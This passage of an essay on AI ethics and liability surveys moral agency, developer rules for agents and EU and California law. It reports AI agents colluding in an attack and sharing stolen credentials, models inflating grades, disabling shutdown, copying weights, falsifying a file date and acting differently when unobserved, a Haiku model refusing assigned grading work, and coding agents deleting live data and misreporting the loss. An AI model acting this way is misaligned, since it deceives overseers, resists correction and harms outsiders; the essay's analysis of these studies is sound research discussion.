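Ashrafian answers that argument with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a programmer wants to ensure that a military robot will consider the welfare of civilians, so she fits a device that will force it to do so if it decides not to. The robot decides on its own to help the injured children, and the device never switches on. The robot could not have done otherwise, but because the device played no part in what happened, the robot still seems to deserve the credit.

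If this is right, being unable to act differently doesn't rule out responsibility. But the example assumes that the robot decided to help for reasons of its own, which most critics of machine agency doubt.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoided the question of minds altogether in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They proposed that something is an agent if it meets three conditions:

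- It is interactive, so it and its surroundings affect each other.
- It is autonomous, so it can change its own state without an outside trigger.
- It is adaptable, so its experience can change the rules by which it acts.

An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. Whether something meets the conditions for agency, such as adaptability, depends on how closely one looks, since a program that seems adaptable to its users may look like a fixed set of rules to its programmer.

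OpenAI's agents in July would probably qualify. They exchanged messages, took unprompted steps and changed their methods based on what they learned. Floridi and Sanders would call such agents accountable, meaning they are the source of a harm and people may correct, disconnect or delete them. They would not call the agents responsible, because praise and blame require intentions and other mental states.

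This vocabulary is useful, but it doesn't give the agents obligations of the usual kind. A lift ought to stop level with the floor, and an engineer may disconnect it if it doesn't, but the lift has no duty to its passengers. An agent is far more complicated than a lift, but Floridi and Sanders would have to show that the complexity adds a duty and not only a greater capacity for harm.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes the opposite view. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), a title that has attracted much criticism, she argued that robots are tools that people design and own, and that treating them as persons lets their makers avoid responsibility. She also helped write principles for roboticists that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, published in 2011 with its counterpart for the arts and humanities. One is that "humans, not robots,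 are responsible agents". Under others, robots are products, and it should be clear who is legally responsible for each one.

Both views allow people to disconnect a dangerous agent, but they differ over what remains to be done afterwards. OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the July attack, but this did nothing to help Hugging Face. If people held the model accountable, they might think nothing more needed to be done once it was removed. That risk is a good practical reason to side with Bryson about agents like today's, though it doesn't prove that no machine could ever have a duty.

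### Whether robots can be wronged

A newborn baby has no duties, but people can wrong it. So even if Bryson is right that robots are not responsible for anything, it could still be possible to wrong one.

Most philosophers would say the answer depends on whether the robot can feel anything, or at least has interests of its own. A researcher quoted in Particle's *AI and kindness* thinks that current AI systems are not yet sentient, but that the best theories of consciousness allow for a conscious AI. If an AI were conscious, we would have a duty at least to try not to harm it. *A New Charter of Ethics and Rights of Artificial Consciousness* (2020) argues that any charter of rights needs a working definition of consciousness so that people can tell which machines it covers.

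Conversation is poor evidence that a robot has feelings, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain or fear whether or not it feels anything. People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing signs of suffering in beings very unlike themselves, as many once did with animals.

Ashrafian's argument about what cruelty reveals about us might seem to avoid this problem, because it could apply to machines that feel nothing. Immanuel Kant similarly believed that people have no duties to a dog, but that a man who is cruel to dogs becomes harder in his dealings with people.

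But this depends on how the spectators understand what they are watching. Audiences have enjoyed televised fights between remote-controlled robots for decades, and few people consider this cruel, because nobody thinks the machines mind. A fight between humanoid robots that begged for mercy might be different. Even then, the argument would give the organisers a duty to the audience or to society, not to the losing robot.

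Since people decide what robots are like, Bryson thinks the same uncertainty is a reason to avoid building any to which they would have obligations. This works only if builders can tell in advance which robots those would be. If they can't, they might create a being that can suffer, even if they call it a tool.

Ashrafian's law requires robots to be both moral agents and moral patients, and no existing machine has been shown to be either. If robots can have interests but not duties, a robot that harmed another would be like a dog that bit another dog, and their owners would be obliged to keep them apart.

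### Developers' rules for dealing with other agents

Companies have to decide how their agents should treat each other before philosophers agree on whether robots can have obligations. In a classification that appears in *Machine ethics*, James Moor distinguished machines that can work with ethical rules from "full ethical agents", which also have consciousness, intentions and free will, as adult humans do. A developer can try to build a machine that works with ethical rules without claiming that it is a full ethical agent.

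OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their models' behaviour, but the two companies approach other agents differently. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI is mainly concerned with whose instructions the model should follow. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Instructions in quoted text, attached files or tool output have no authority by default. If one of these contains the message "Copy this file to my server", the model should treat it as information about what someone wants, not as an order.

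The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude likewise says that Claude need not obey agents that are not its principals, but it also gives advice about loyalty and character. Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and wary of those that show ill intent. It should not collude with other AIs, including copies of itself, to escape human control, and it should report such behaviour to the people it works for.

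A rule about authority would not have been enough on the OpenAI message board. An agent can know that a request has no authority and still decide to help, as a person might when a stranger asks for directions. Many agents in July seem to have joined the attack because they thought it would be useful, not because they believed they had to obey. A rule against collusion addresses this more directly, but writing it down doesn't ensure that models will follow it. Researchers began to test one part of this problem in 2026.

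### Protecting other models from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether a model would protect another model when its task required it not to. They placed eight models from American and Chinese developers in an imaginary company called OpenBrain. In one task, the model graded a second agent's financial results. The results clearly deserved a C, but the company would shut the second agent down if it got that grade. In another task, the model moved files off an old server and was supposed to leave behind the second agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

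The models were told only that they had dealt with the other agent before. Nobody told them to protect it. In one version, the model read a note that said the two had played 47 rounds of games about trust and gave an overall trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by raising its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying its weights to another server, or behaving differently when they believed no one was watching. They did this even for uncooperative agents, though more often for cooperative ones.

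Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97% of trials, and it disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when a partner was present, compared with 1% when it was alone.

The researchers calculated the rates in different ways. A model may give generous grades even when nothing depends on them, so for inflated grades the researchers subtracted the rate in a version without the shutdown rule. If a model inflated grades in 50% of trials with the rule and 35% without it, its score would be 15 percentage points. For copied weights, they counted how often copying happened, with no subtraction.

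Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. Kahn wonders whether Anthropic's constitution contributed, since it tells Claude that the company will try to preserve the weights of retired models, although it doesn't tell Claude to protect them. But Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, before publishing the current constitution, so this explanation works only if the model's training already included similar ideas.

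An open refusal still obstructs the company, but much less than a false grade does. After a refusal, the manager knows the task is undone and can shut the agent down herself. If the agent reports a B instead of a C, she doesn't know there is anything to correct.

### Explanations for the protection

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models act this way. The models may be playing a role that the scenario suggests, imitating human stories about loyalty, or overgeneralizing from their training to avoid harm. The team doesn't rule out a real motive to preserve other models.

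The wording of a task can greatly affect whether a model schemes. Kahn describes research by Google DeepMind on earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid their own shutdown. When the researchers removed language that stressed the importance of the model's goal, the scheming almost disappeared. Song says her team's prompts contained no such language.

But they did contain other instructions that could matter. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, which describes the team's follow-up tests, reproduces the standard prompt. It told models that they could not ask for clarification and did not need permission to complete the task. A human employee who was unsure whether to destroy a colleague's work would probably ask someone, but the prompt ruled this out.

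Some of the behaviour also looks more like caution than loyalty. In one example, a user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to clear a server before the company retired it. The model copied the other agent's 765-gigabyte weights file to a second server, cleared the first and reported the copy in its final message. The company's notice did not prohibit copies, and a careful administrator might well have backed up such a valuable file.

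Another example is harder to excuse. The company's rule was to move only files updated in 2025 or later, and the weights dated from 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the date on the weights file to make it qualify, then moved it. It did disclose this in its report, and gave the high trust score as the reason.

The follow-up includes a good test of whether caution explains the rescues. In one version the file at risk is the other agent's weights, and in another it is a larger and more recent database of customer transactions. The company states in both versions that it no longer needs the file. A model that is only being careful with valuable data should rescue the database at least as often as the weights.

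The team also made some models choose between saving the other agent's weights and saving a file, such as visa papers, that belonged to a human partner with the same trust score. There was room for only one. In some runs, models made room for both by moving company files. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete a transaction archive that record-keeping rules required the company to keep.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* reports a replication with five of the original models. The effect had the same direction in most scenarios, but its size sometimes differed. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash, so the 99.7% figure may no longer describe the model that customers use.

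One test in the replication replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose her job if she got a low score. The four models tested protected her about as much as they protected an agent. The test can't rule out a small difference, but it counts against the idea that the models have a special loyalty to other machines. They may just be reluctant to get any colleague dismissed.

That motive is more sympathetic, but it would still make them unreliable supervisors. Suppose a lenient reviewer passes a failing agent 30% of the time. If a company adds an equally lenient reviewer whose mistakes are independent, both will pass the agent only 9% of the time. If the second reviewer is instead a copy of the first and is lenient for the same reasons, both may pass the agent nearly 30% of the time, so the second review would catch almost nothing the first missed.

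A company could reduce the problem by not telling the reviewer what will happen to an agent with a low score. The reviewer would then have less reason to inflate the score, and a person could decide whether to shut the agent down. This wouldn't help if the reviewer guessed the consequences.

### Following the majority

An agent can also serve a group by adopting its opinions. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 openly available models questions with one correct answer, along with replies from seven other participants who all chose the same wrong answer. When the participants had no labels, the models switched from their own answer to the group's 13.3% of the time.

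The researchers then divided the participants into groups and told each model which group it belonged to. The table gives the share of trials in which models adopted the wrong answer.

| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems and humans** | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| **Model's own family and GPT models** | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| **"Blue" and "Green"** | 16.4% | 4.2% |

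Models followed a wrong majority somewhat more often when it was labelled as AI systems than when it had no label. Labelling the majority as human made no clear difference. The meaningless colour labels had the strongest effect. Soffer and colleagues point out that a model that rejects Group Green's wrong answer has only given it less weight because of the label, without checking it and finding the mistake.

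These effects are modest. In the human experiment that inspired the study, people went along with a wrong answer from their own group 58% of the time. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, their rate of going along with an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7% and most of the differences between groups disappeared.

Reasoning may not always help as much, though. *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One* describes a study by Dahlia Shehata and Ming Li of the University of Waterloo, in which a model read that several named models had already agreed on a wrong answer. In one set of tasks, accuracy fell from 100% to 23%, although the model's internal reasoning still averaged 0.68 for validity. This suggests that a model can work out the right answer and then not give it. The study doesn't show what happens in a live discussion, because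 the other models' agreement was only a piece of text.

Adding an honest agent to the group isn't a reliable remedy. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a model facing six others conformed far more when all six agreed than when one dissented, much as people do. But Soffer and colleagues found that a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made no difference. When the majority came from the model's group and the dissenter from the other group, the model adopted the wrong answer even more often, in 21.4% of trials. The two studies used different models and methods, so it isn't clear which result would hold for the agents companies use now.

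### Cooperation with peers and loyalty to principals

Agents should still be able to trust and help one another. The two clinics' agents that hoarded gloves would both have done better by cooperating. Following others can also be sensible. In the group discussions that *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) analyses, groups did better when an agent switched to a majority answer that was better than its own, and worse when it switched to a worse one. A single switch could be enough to change how well the group did, so an agent needs a way to judge the answer itself, rather than a general policy of following or resisting the majority.

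The test in Anthropic's constitution for a message between agents is whether the humans they work for would approve of it if they fully understood it. The first note in OpenAI's package store, a request for a missing file, might well have passed, but a message that shared stolen credentials would have failed. The test is less useful if an agent is bad at predicting what the person it works for would approve of, as the book-trading agents in Project Swap often were.

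More seriously, it also fails to protect third parties. Two glove sellers might be delighted to learn that their agents were keeping prices high together, but the clinics would still pay too much. Besides loyalty to its principal, an agent needs a rule against helping its principal, or another agent, harm outsiders in ways the principal would have no right to harm them herself.

If such rules conflict with what the group wants, the agent has to be willing to act alone. Refusing to take part is a start, but the July attack showed that a few refusals don't stop a large group. Telling a person could stop it. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently had only a 1% chance of reporting the attack. The chance that none would report it is 0.99^1200, or about six in a million.

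In reality none of them did, perhaps partly because agents running on the same model and reading the same message board don't decide independently. If they all find the same excuse convincing, 1,200 of them may be hardly more likely to raise the alarm than one. A developer that wants agents to report each other would therefore have to test each one in a group whose other members have already agreed to keep going.

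## What do creators owe, and what does the law require?

Anyone who puts an agent to work among other agents exposes outsiders to a risk they did not choose, which is a reason to think creators owe something before any harm occurs. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) describes three grounds for holding people responsible: they were at fault, they could have prevented the harm, or they benefited from the activity that caused it. All three require some control or influence. Custers and colleagues expect benefit to matter more as agents become more autonomous, because creators may then be unable to prevent some harms.

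### Testing agents in groups

Whoever is able to test agents together has a duty to do it. In the case of the ruined glove supplier, a vendor that had sold all 100 purchasing agents could have simulated them as a group, but neither the supplier nor its workers could.

The duty has limits, because testing costs money. Suppose the simulation costs $5,000 and would prevent a run that costs the workers $1 million in wages. The simulation is worth doing if the chance of such a run is above one in 200. The vendor can't know the exact chance, but it only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

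No creator can test its agent with every other agent. A reasonable minimum would include tests with copies of the agent, the agents it is most likely to meet, and a group that is already misbehaving. Creators should also test what a group can do, because 1,000 agents might be able to break into a server even if each is too weak to do it alone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that a group routinely solves although none of its members can.

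OpenAI plans more training and tests in which agents interact, to make the agents harder to manipulate through unverified channels. It also plans to test models that it uses only internally. The plan dates from August 2026 and gives no results for these tests.

Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose a market in which agents deal with one another while cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check payments, code and messages before these affected anything outside. The proposal is meant for large future networks, and they report no trial of it. Anthropic's staff market and the two-week test of OpenClaw agents show that small group tests are practical. But OpenAI also meant to keep its agents off the internet in July, so the creators of an isolated market would have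 to test whether the isolation works.

### A way to stop and ask

A manager who sets an impossible sales target and fires everyone who misses it is partly to blame when staff falsify their figures. Creators choose their agents' tasks and rewards, so they can be at fault in the same way.

One remedy is to give an agent partial credit for reporting that it is stuck, but too much credit discourages honest work. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, a failure earns 0 and a report earns 0.3, and the scorer can't tell which tasks are impossible. An agent with an impossible task and a 10% chance of cheating successfully expects 0.1 from cheating, so it does better to report. But so does an agent with a 20% chance of solving its task honestly, and the creator loses some correct solutions. Credit of 0.15 would deter the cheating without deterring the honest work. If cheating succeeds more often than honest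 work, no amount of credit can do this, and the creator has to make cheating harder first.

OpenAI's plan does not describe any trial of rewarding an agent for stopping. Its closest measure is training models to be more honest about their uncertainty and failures.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) recommend in *The accountability vacuum* that agents already in use prefer reversible actions and ask a person before exceeding their authority. The person needs to know why the agent proposes the action, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result. She also needs enough time to decide and the ability to refuse without the agent bypassing her. Medsker and Virmani think most current systems give her little more than a box to tick. An agent that asks about everything would make her review even less meaningful, since people who approve 200 requests a day soon stop reading them.

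### Records

Usually only the creator can record what its agent did. Without a record, the people the agent harmed can't find out what happened, and the creator can't give them the explanation it may owe them.

Medsker and Virmani call for permanent logs, written while the agent acts, of the tools it uses, the data it reads and its exchanges with other agents. An account the agent writes afterwards is a poor substitute. In 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's database during a freeze on changes. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it by hand.

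Logs of this kind are practical within one firm, and the test by Nian and colleagues suggests that they barely slow an agent down. Logs from different firms are difficult to match. Reid and colleagues list standards for identifying agents among the infrastructure still missing. If the distributor logs the glove maker's agent as "seller 7" and the glove maker logs it under another name, the two records may not match up even if both are complete.

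### Stopping a run

Someone who starts a dangerous process and could stop it is at fault if she ignores a good warning. OpenAI is developing tools that would let its staff halt all tests of a certain kind, or all tests that use a certain type of agent. It is also writing rules on who may pause or end a run and which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Much of this work was unfinished in August 2026.

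Even if all of this works, stopping agents takes time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so agents could continue for about an hour.

Some harm happens much faster. Medsker and Virmani describe an incident in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a service that customers were using. Kiro deleted the service's whole environment to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon required two people to approve changes by human engineers, but it had never extended that rule to agents. Amazon blamed the engineer, whose permissions were too broad.

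When agents can do damage faster than anyone can stop them, their creators have to restrict beforehand what the agents are able to do, for example by denying them permission to delete live data. Instructions are not a reliable barrier, since Replit's agent deleted live data despite clear instructions to leave it alone.

### Telling and compensating

A creator often has information that victims need, such as which passwords its agents have stolen. Sharing it takes little effort and can prevent further harm. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the break-in, and told the public a day later. The delay came before that, while OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. A duty to warn therefore does little good unless the creator also monitors its agents.

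OpenAI plans to settle who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the company to judge when notifying them is appropriate. The plan does not mention compensation.

One reason to compensate strangers for losses from a company's risky activity is that the company benefits from it. If strangers bear those losses themselves, they are in effect subsidising the company, whether or not it is at fault.

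A fund could compensate victims when nobody can tell which company is liable. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that Felix Methmann, of Germany's consumer federation, suggested such a fund at a parliamentary hearing. It would resemble the one that protects German holidaymakers when a tour operator goes bankrupt, and the state would not finance it. Methmann proposed creating it only if future incidents show a need.

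### Coordinating with other creators

Neither of the clinics whose agents hoarded gloves could have solved the problem by improving its own agent. When two creators can prevent a problem only by acting together, each owes the other at least a serious attempt to agree on rules.

Reid and colleagues advise a firm to first work out which rules it can assume its agent shares with the agents it will meet. The firm then decides whether to deploy the agent, and with which controls. For each risk, their framework identifies who can act, or describes the gap if nobody can. Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry but report no trial of the framework, and they leave policy recommendations to others.

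Tomašev and colleagues propose combining four layers of protection: market rules, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Their argument depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If the monitor and the agents it watches run on the same model, one blind spot could cause both to fail.

The law also limits coordination. Two glove sellers could safely agree on a shared stop signal or a common format for logs. But if they agreed on how their agents would respond to each other's price cuts, they would be fixing prices.

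### Harm that nobody foresaw

One objection to all these duties is that creators cannot be obliged to prevent what no one can foresee. OpenAI did not expect its agents to turn a store of software packages into a message board, and the owners of the 100 purchasing agents did not expect a run.

But creators can have a duty to guard against a kind of harm without predicting a particular event, like the zookeeper with the tiger. Keeping records and being able to stop a run are useful whatever form the harm takes. Creators can also be at fault for their ignorance if a simple test would have removed it.

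The same reasoning appears in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Its preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

The objection has some force for the first run on a supplier, if no reasonable test would have revealed the danger. But it gets weaker with every incident, and since August 2026, no developer can claim that nobody had thought of isolated agents finding a way to communicate.

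### Duties that many people share

When everyone shares a duty, no one may end up being held to it. Custers and colleagues describe this as one type of liability gap, in which several parties are liable and all of them escape liability by blaming one another.

They suggest dividing duties more finely. Someone can have a duty to report a danger without having the duty or the power to remove it. The OpenAI team that saw an agent using the message board in late May may have had no authority to redesign the package store. But it could have told the people who did, and whether it did so doesn't depend on how many other teams could have told them. Firms can also have a duty to report dangers to each other. If the distributor notices that a clinic's agent is ordering ten times what the clinic needs, it can tell the clinic without having to repair the agent.

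Custers and colleagues also propose that the law could presume everyone involved liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. Blaming someone else would then not be enough to avoid liability. But a small firm that supplied one harmless component would have to pay lawyers to prove that it owed no such duty. Custers and colleagues concede that their approach might discourage innovation and would not close every gap. The duty to report is easier to justify because reporting costs so little.

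### When not to deploy

How closely creators need to watch their agents depends on how much harm the agents could do before anyone stopped them, and to whom. Creators don't have to watch everything. If two agents haggle badly over a second-hand snowboard, for example, someone overpays by a few dollars.

A plausible rule is that creators should not deploy agents that could seriously and irreversibly harm people who haven't accepted the risk, before anyone could notice and stop the harm. An exception would be reasonable if technical barriers prevented the agents from causing such harm.

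Suppose the glove supplier cannot be saved after 80 cancellations. If the agents can send all 80 within ten minutes and people take an hour to reach a decision after an alert, human oversight cannot protect the supplier. A marketplace operator could limit cancellations to five an hour, so that 80 would take 16 hours and people would have time to talk. If nobody can impose such a limit, the buyers should not let their agents cancel without approval.

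Holding agents back can also harm people, such as patients whom a hospital could treat sooner if agents were allowed to find their records. This is a good reason to look for safeguards that allow deployment, but a weaker reason to deploy without them, particularly when the company making the decision would profit and strangers would bear the risk.

The rule should also cover internal tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test rather than a product, but that did not make Hugging Face any safer.

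### Liability in the European Union

The directive replaces product liability rules from 1985. It lets a person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving fault, and it explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet.

The EU Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction moved the start forward by a day. Member states have to turn the directive into national law, but in August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Five countries, including Spain and Portugal, had made no visible progress. Germany published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally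 can't use the directive itself to sue a company.

A second EU law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to bring. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. National law still governs these claims.

The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties before any harm occurs, with stricter ones for riskier systems. It doesn't fit interacting agents well, because it mostly assesses systems one at a time by their intended use. An agent that buys gloves would not normally count as high-risk, and it would stay in the same category if 99 others joined it. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Medsker and Virmani add that the EU has delayed meaningful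 enforcement until 2027–2028.

### A claim against two firms

Imagine two robots in the corridor of a Berlin hospital in 2027, both new to the market that year. Firm A's robot delivers medicines and backs away when another machine comes close. Firm B's robot cleans floors and moves into any free space in front of it. When they meet, the delivery robot backs away and the cleaning robot moves into the gap. This repeats several times until the delivery robot reverses around a corner and knocks down a visitor. She breaks her hip, and her medical costs and lost earnings come to €30,000.

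The directive covers her claim because she is a natural person with a physical injury. The hospital could not claim under it for a trolley that the robot crushed, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

She must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. In deciding this, the court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This helps her against A, since hospitals often have cleaning machines.

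Her case against B is weaker because B's robot touched nobody, and the provision concerns how other products affect the product in question, not the reverse. The court must still consider all the circumstances, so her claim might still succeed.

She needs to win against only one of them. If A's robot was defective, A owes her the full €30,000, even though B's robot also played a part. If both robots were defective, she can demand the full amount from either firm, and the firm that pays can try to recover some of it from the other.

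A might argue that nobody could have discovered the problem. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available when the robot was on sale or under A's control, not on what A knew. A trial of the two robots in a corridor would probably have revealed the problem, so the defence looks weak here. It would be stronger if the behaviour appeared only after months of learning in a crowded building. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping the defence in most cases while Finland still excludes it, so the outcome could depend on where the accident happened.

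Evidence is a bigger problem, because A's log may record only that an obstacle kept approaching. If the visitor makes her claim plausible, the court can order A to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand. If A refuses, the court must presume that its robot was defective.

To find out why the other robot kept advancing, she needs B's log. A&O Shearman note that the German parliament extended disclosure to third parties, so a court could order B to produce the log even if she sued only A. B could still withhold trade secrets, and if it disclosed nothing, the court would not presume any defect. If she also sued B, a refusal would count against it, but she would first need enough evidence to make a claim against B plausible, and that evidence may be in the log.

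Neither firm can hand over a log that it never kept. Without a log, a court presumes that the robot was defective only if the law required the robot to keep one.

The directive also provides that if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect is likely. Suppose an expert estimates a 40% chance that only A's robot was defective, a 40% chance that only B's was, and a 20% chance that neither was. There is then an 80% chance that one of the robots was defective. But if "likely" means more likely than not, her claim fails against both firms, because each firm's robot is only 40% likely to have been defective. The directive sets no percentage, so a court could accept a lower probability.

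Her proof is most likely to fail because she can show that the two robots injured her together, but not which of them was less safe than it should have been.

The supplier's former workers could not claim under the directive, because they lost wages without any injury or damage to property, and it does not cover purely financial losses. They would have to rely on national law, which usually requires fault, and each of the 100 buyers could show that its setting was reasonable.

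### California's rule on autonomy

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill that created this provision, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Air Canada had already tried a similar argument. Medsker and Virmani describe the case of Jake Moffatt, who relied on wrong advice about fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that his case was unusually simple, with one victim, one company and one clear cause.

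If the corridor accident happened in California, neither firm could defend itself by saying that its robot had acted on its own. But the provision doesn't by itself make anyone liable. It still allows arguments about causation and foreseeability, and PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, notes that parties can also present evidence of other companies' fault. Each firm could therefore blame the other, and the visitor would still need both logs.

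### Shared pricing algorithms

California also changed its competition law through Assembly Bill 325, which since January 2026 has made it unlawful to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. A common pricing algorithm is one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices.

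This rule would cover two glove sellers who agreed to let the same service set their prices. It would probably not cover sellers whose agents learned to match each other's high prices, as in the experiments by Calvano and Fish. Without an agreement or coercion, sellers would not break the rule just by using the same model. The clinic that overpaid by $6,000 might then have no claim, although there is a good moral argument for returning the money.

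### Law and morality compared

Creators often owe more morally than the law requires. Hugging Face could not use the EU directive against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI never put the research model on the market. Hugging Face might have a claim under other laws, but OpenAI has a moral obligation to it either way. Neither the directive nor California's rule on autonomy directly requires creators to test their agents in groups or to agree on rules with other creators. The prospect of paying damages gives creators a reason to do both, but only to prevent harms for which they could be liable.

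Contracts between companies are another example. Burgess thinks that a user who accepts a software provider's terms takes on most of the risk of using the software. Under the directive, a contract can't limit what a company owes an injured person, which seems right, since the visitor in the corridor signed nothing. But companies can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, even if the other was better able to prevent the harm.

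In other cases the law holds a creator liable for more than it is to blame for. A may have to pay €30,000 even if it tested its robot as carefully as anyone could expect, and even if B's robot did more to cause the accident. If A withholds its records, the court presumes that its robot was defective. If there was no defect, A deserves blame at most for withholding the records. These rules make sense as a way of sharing losses, because A profits from selling robots and can insure itself more easily than a hospital visitor can.

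Paying would not be an admission that A did anything wrong. But after the accident A knows what happens when the two robots meet, so it would be at fault if it let them keep sharing a corridor without making any changes.
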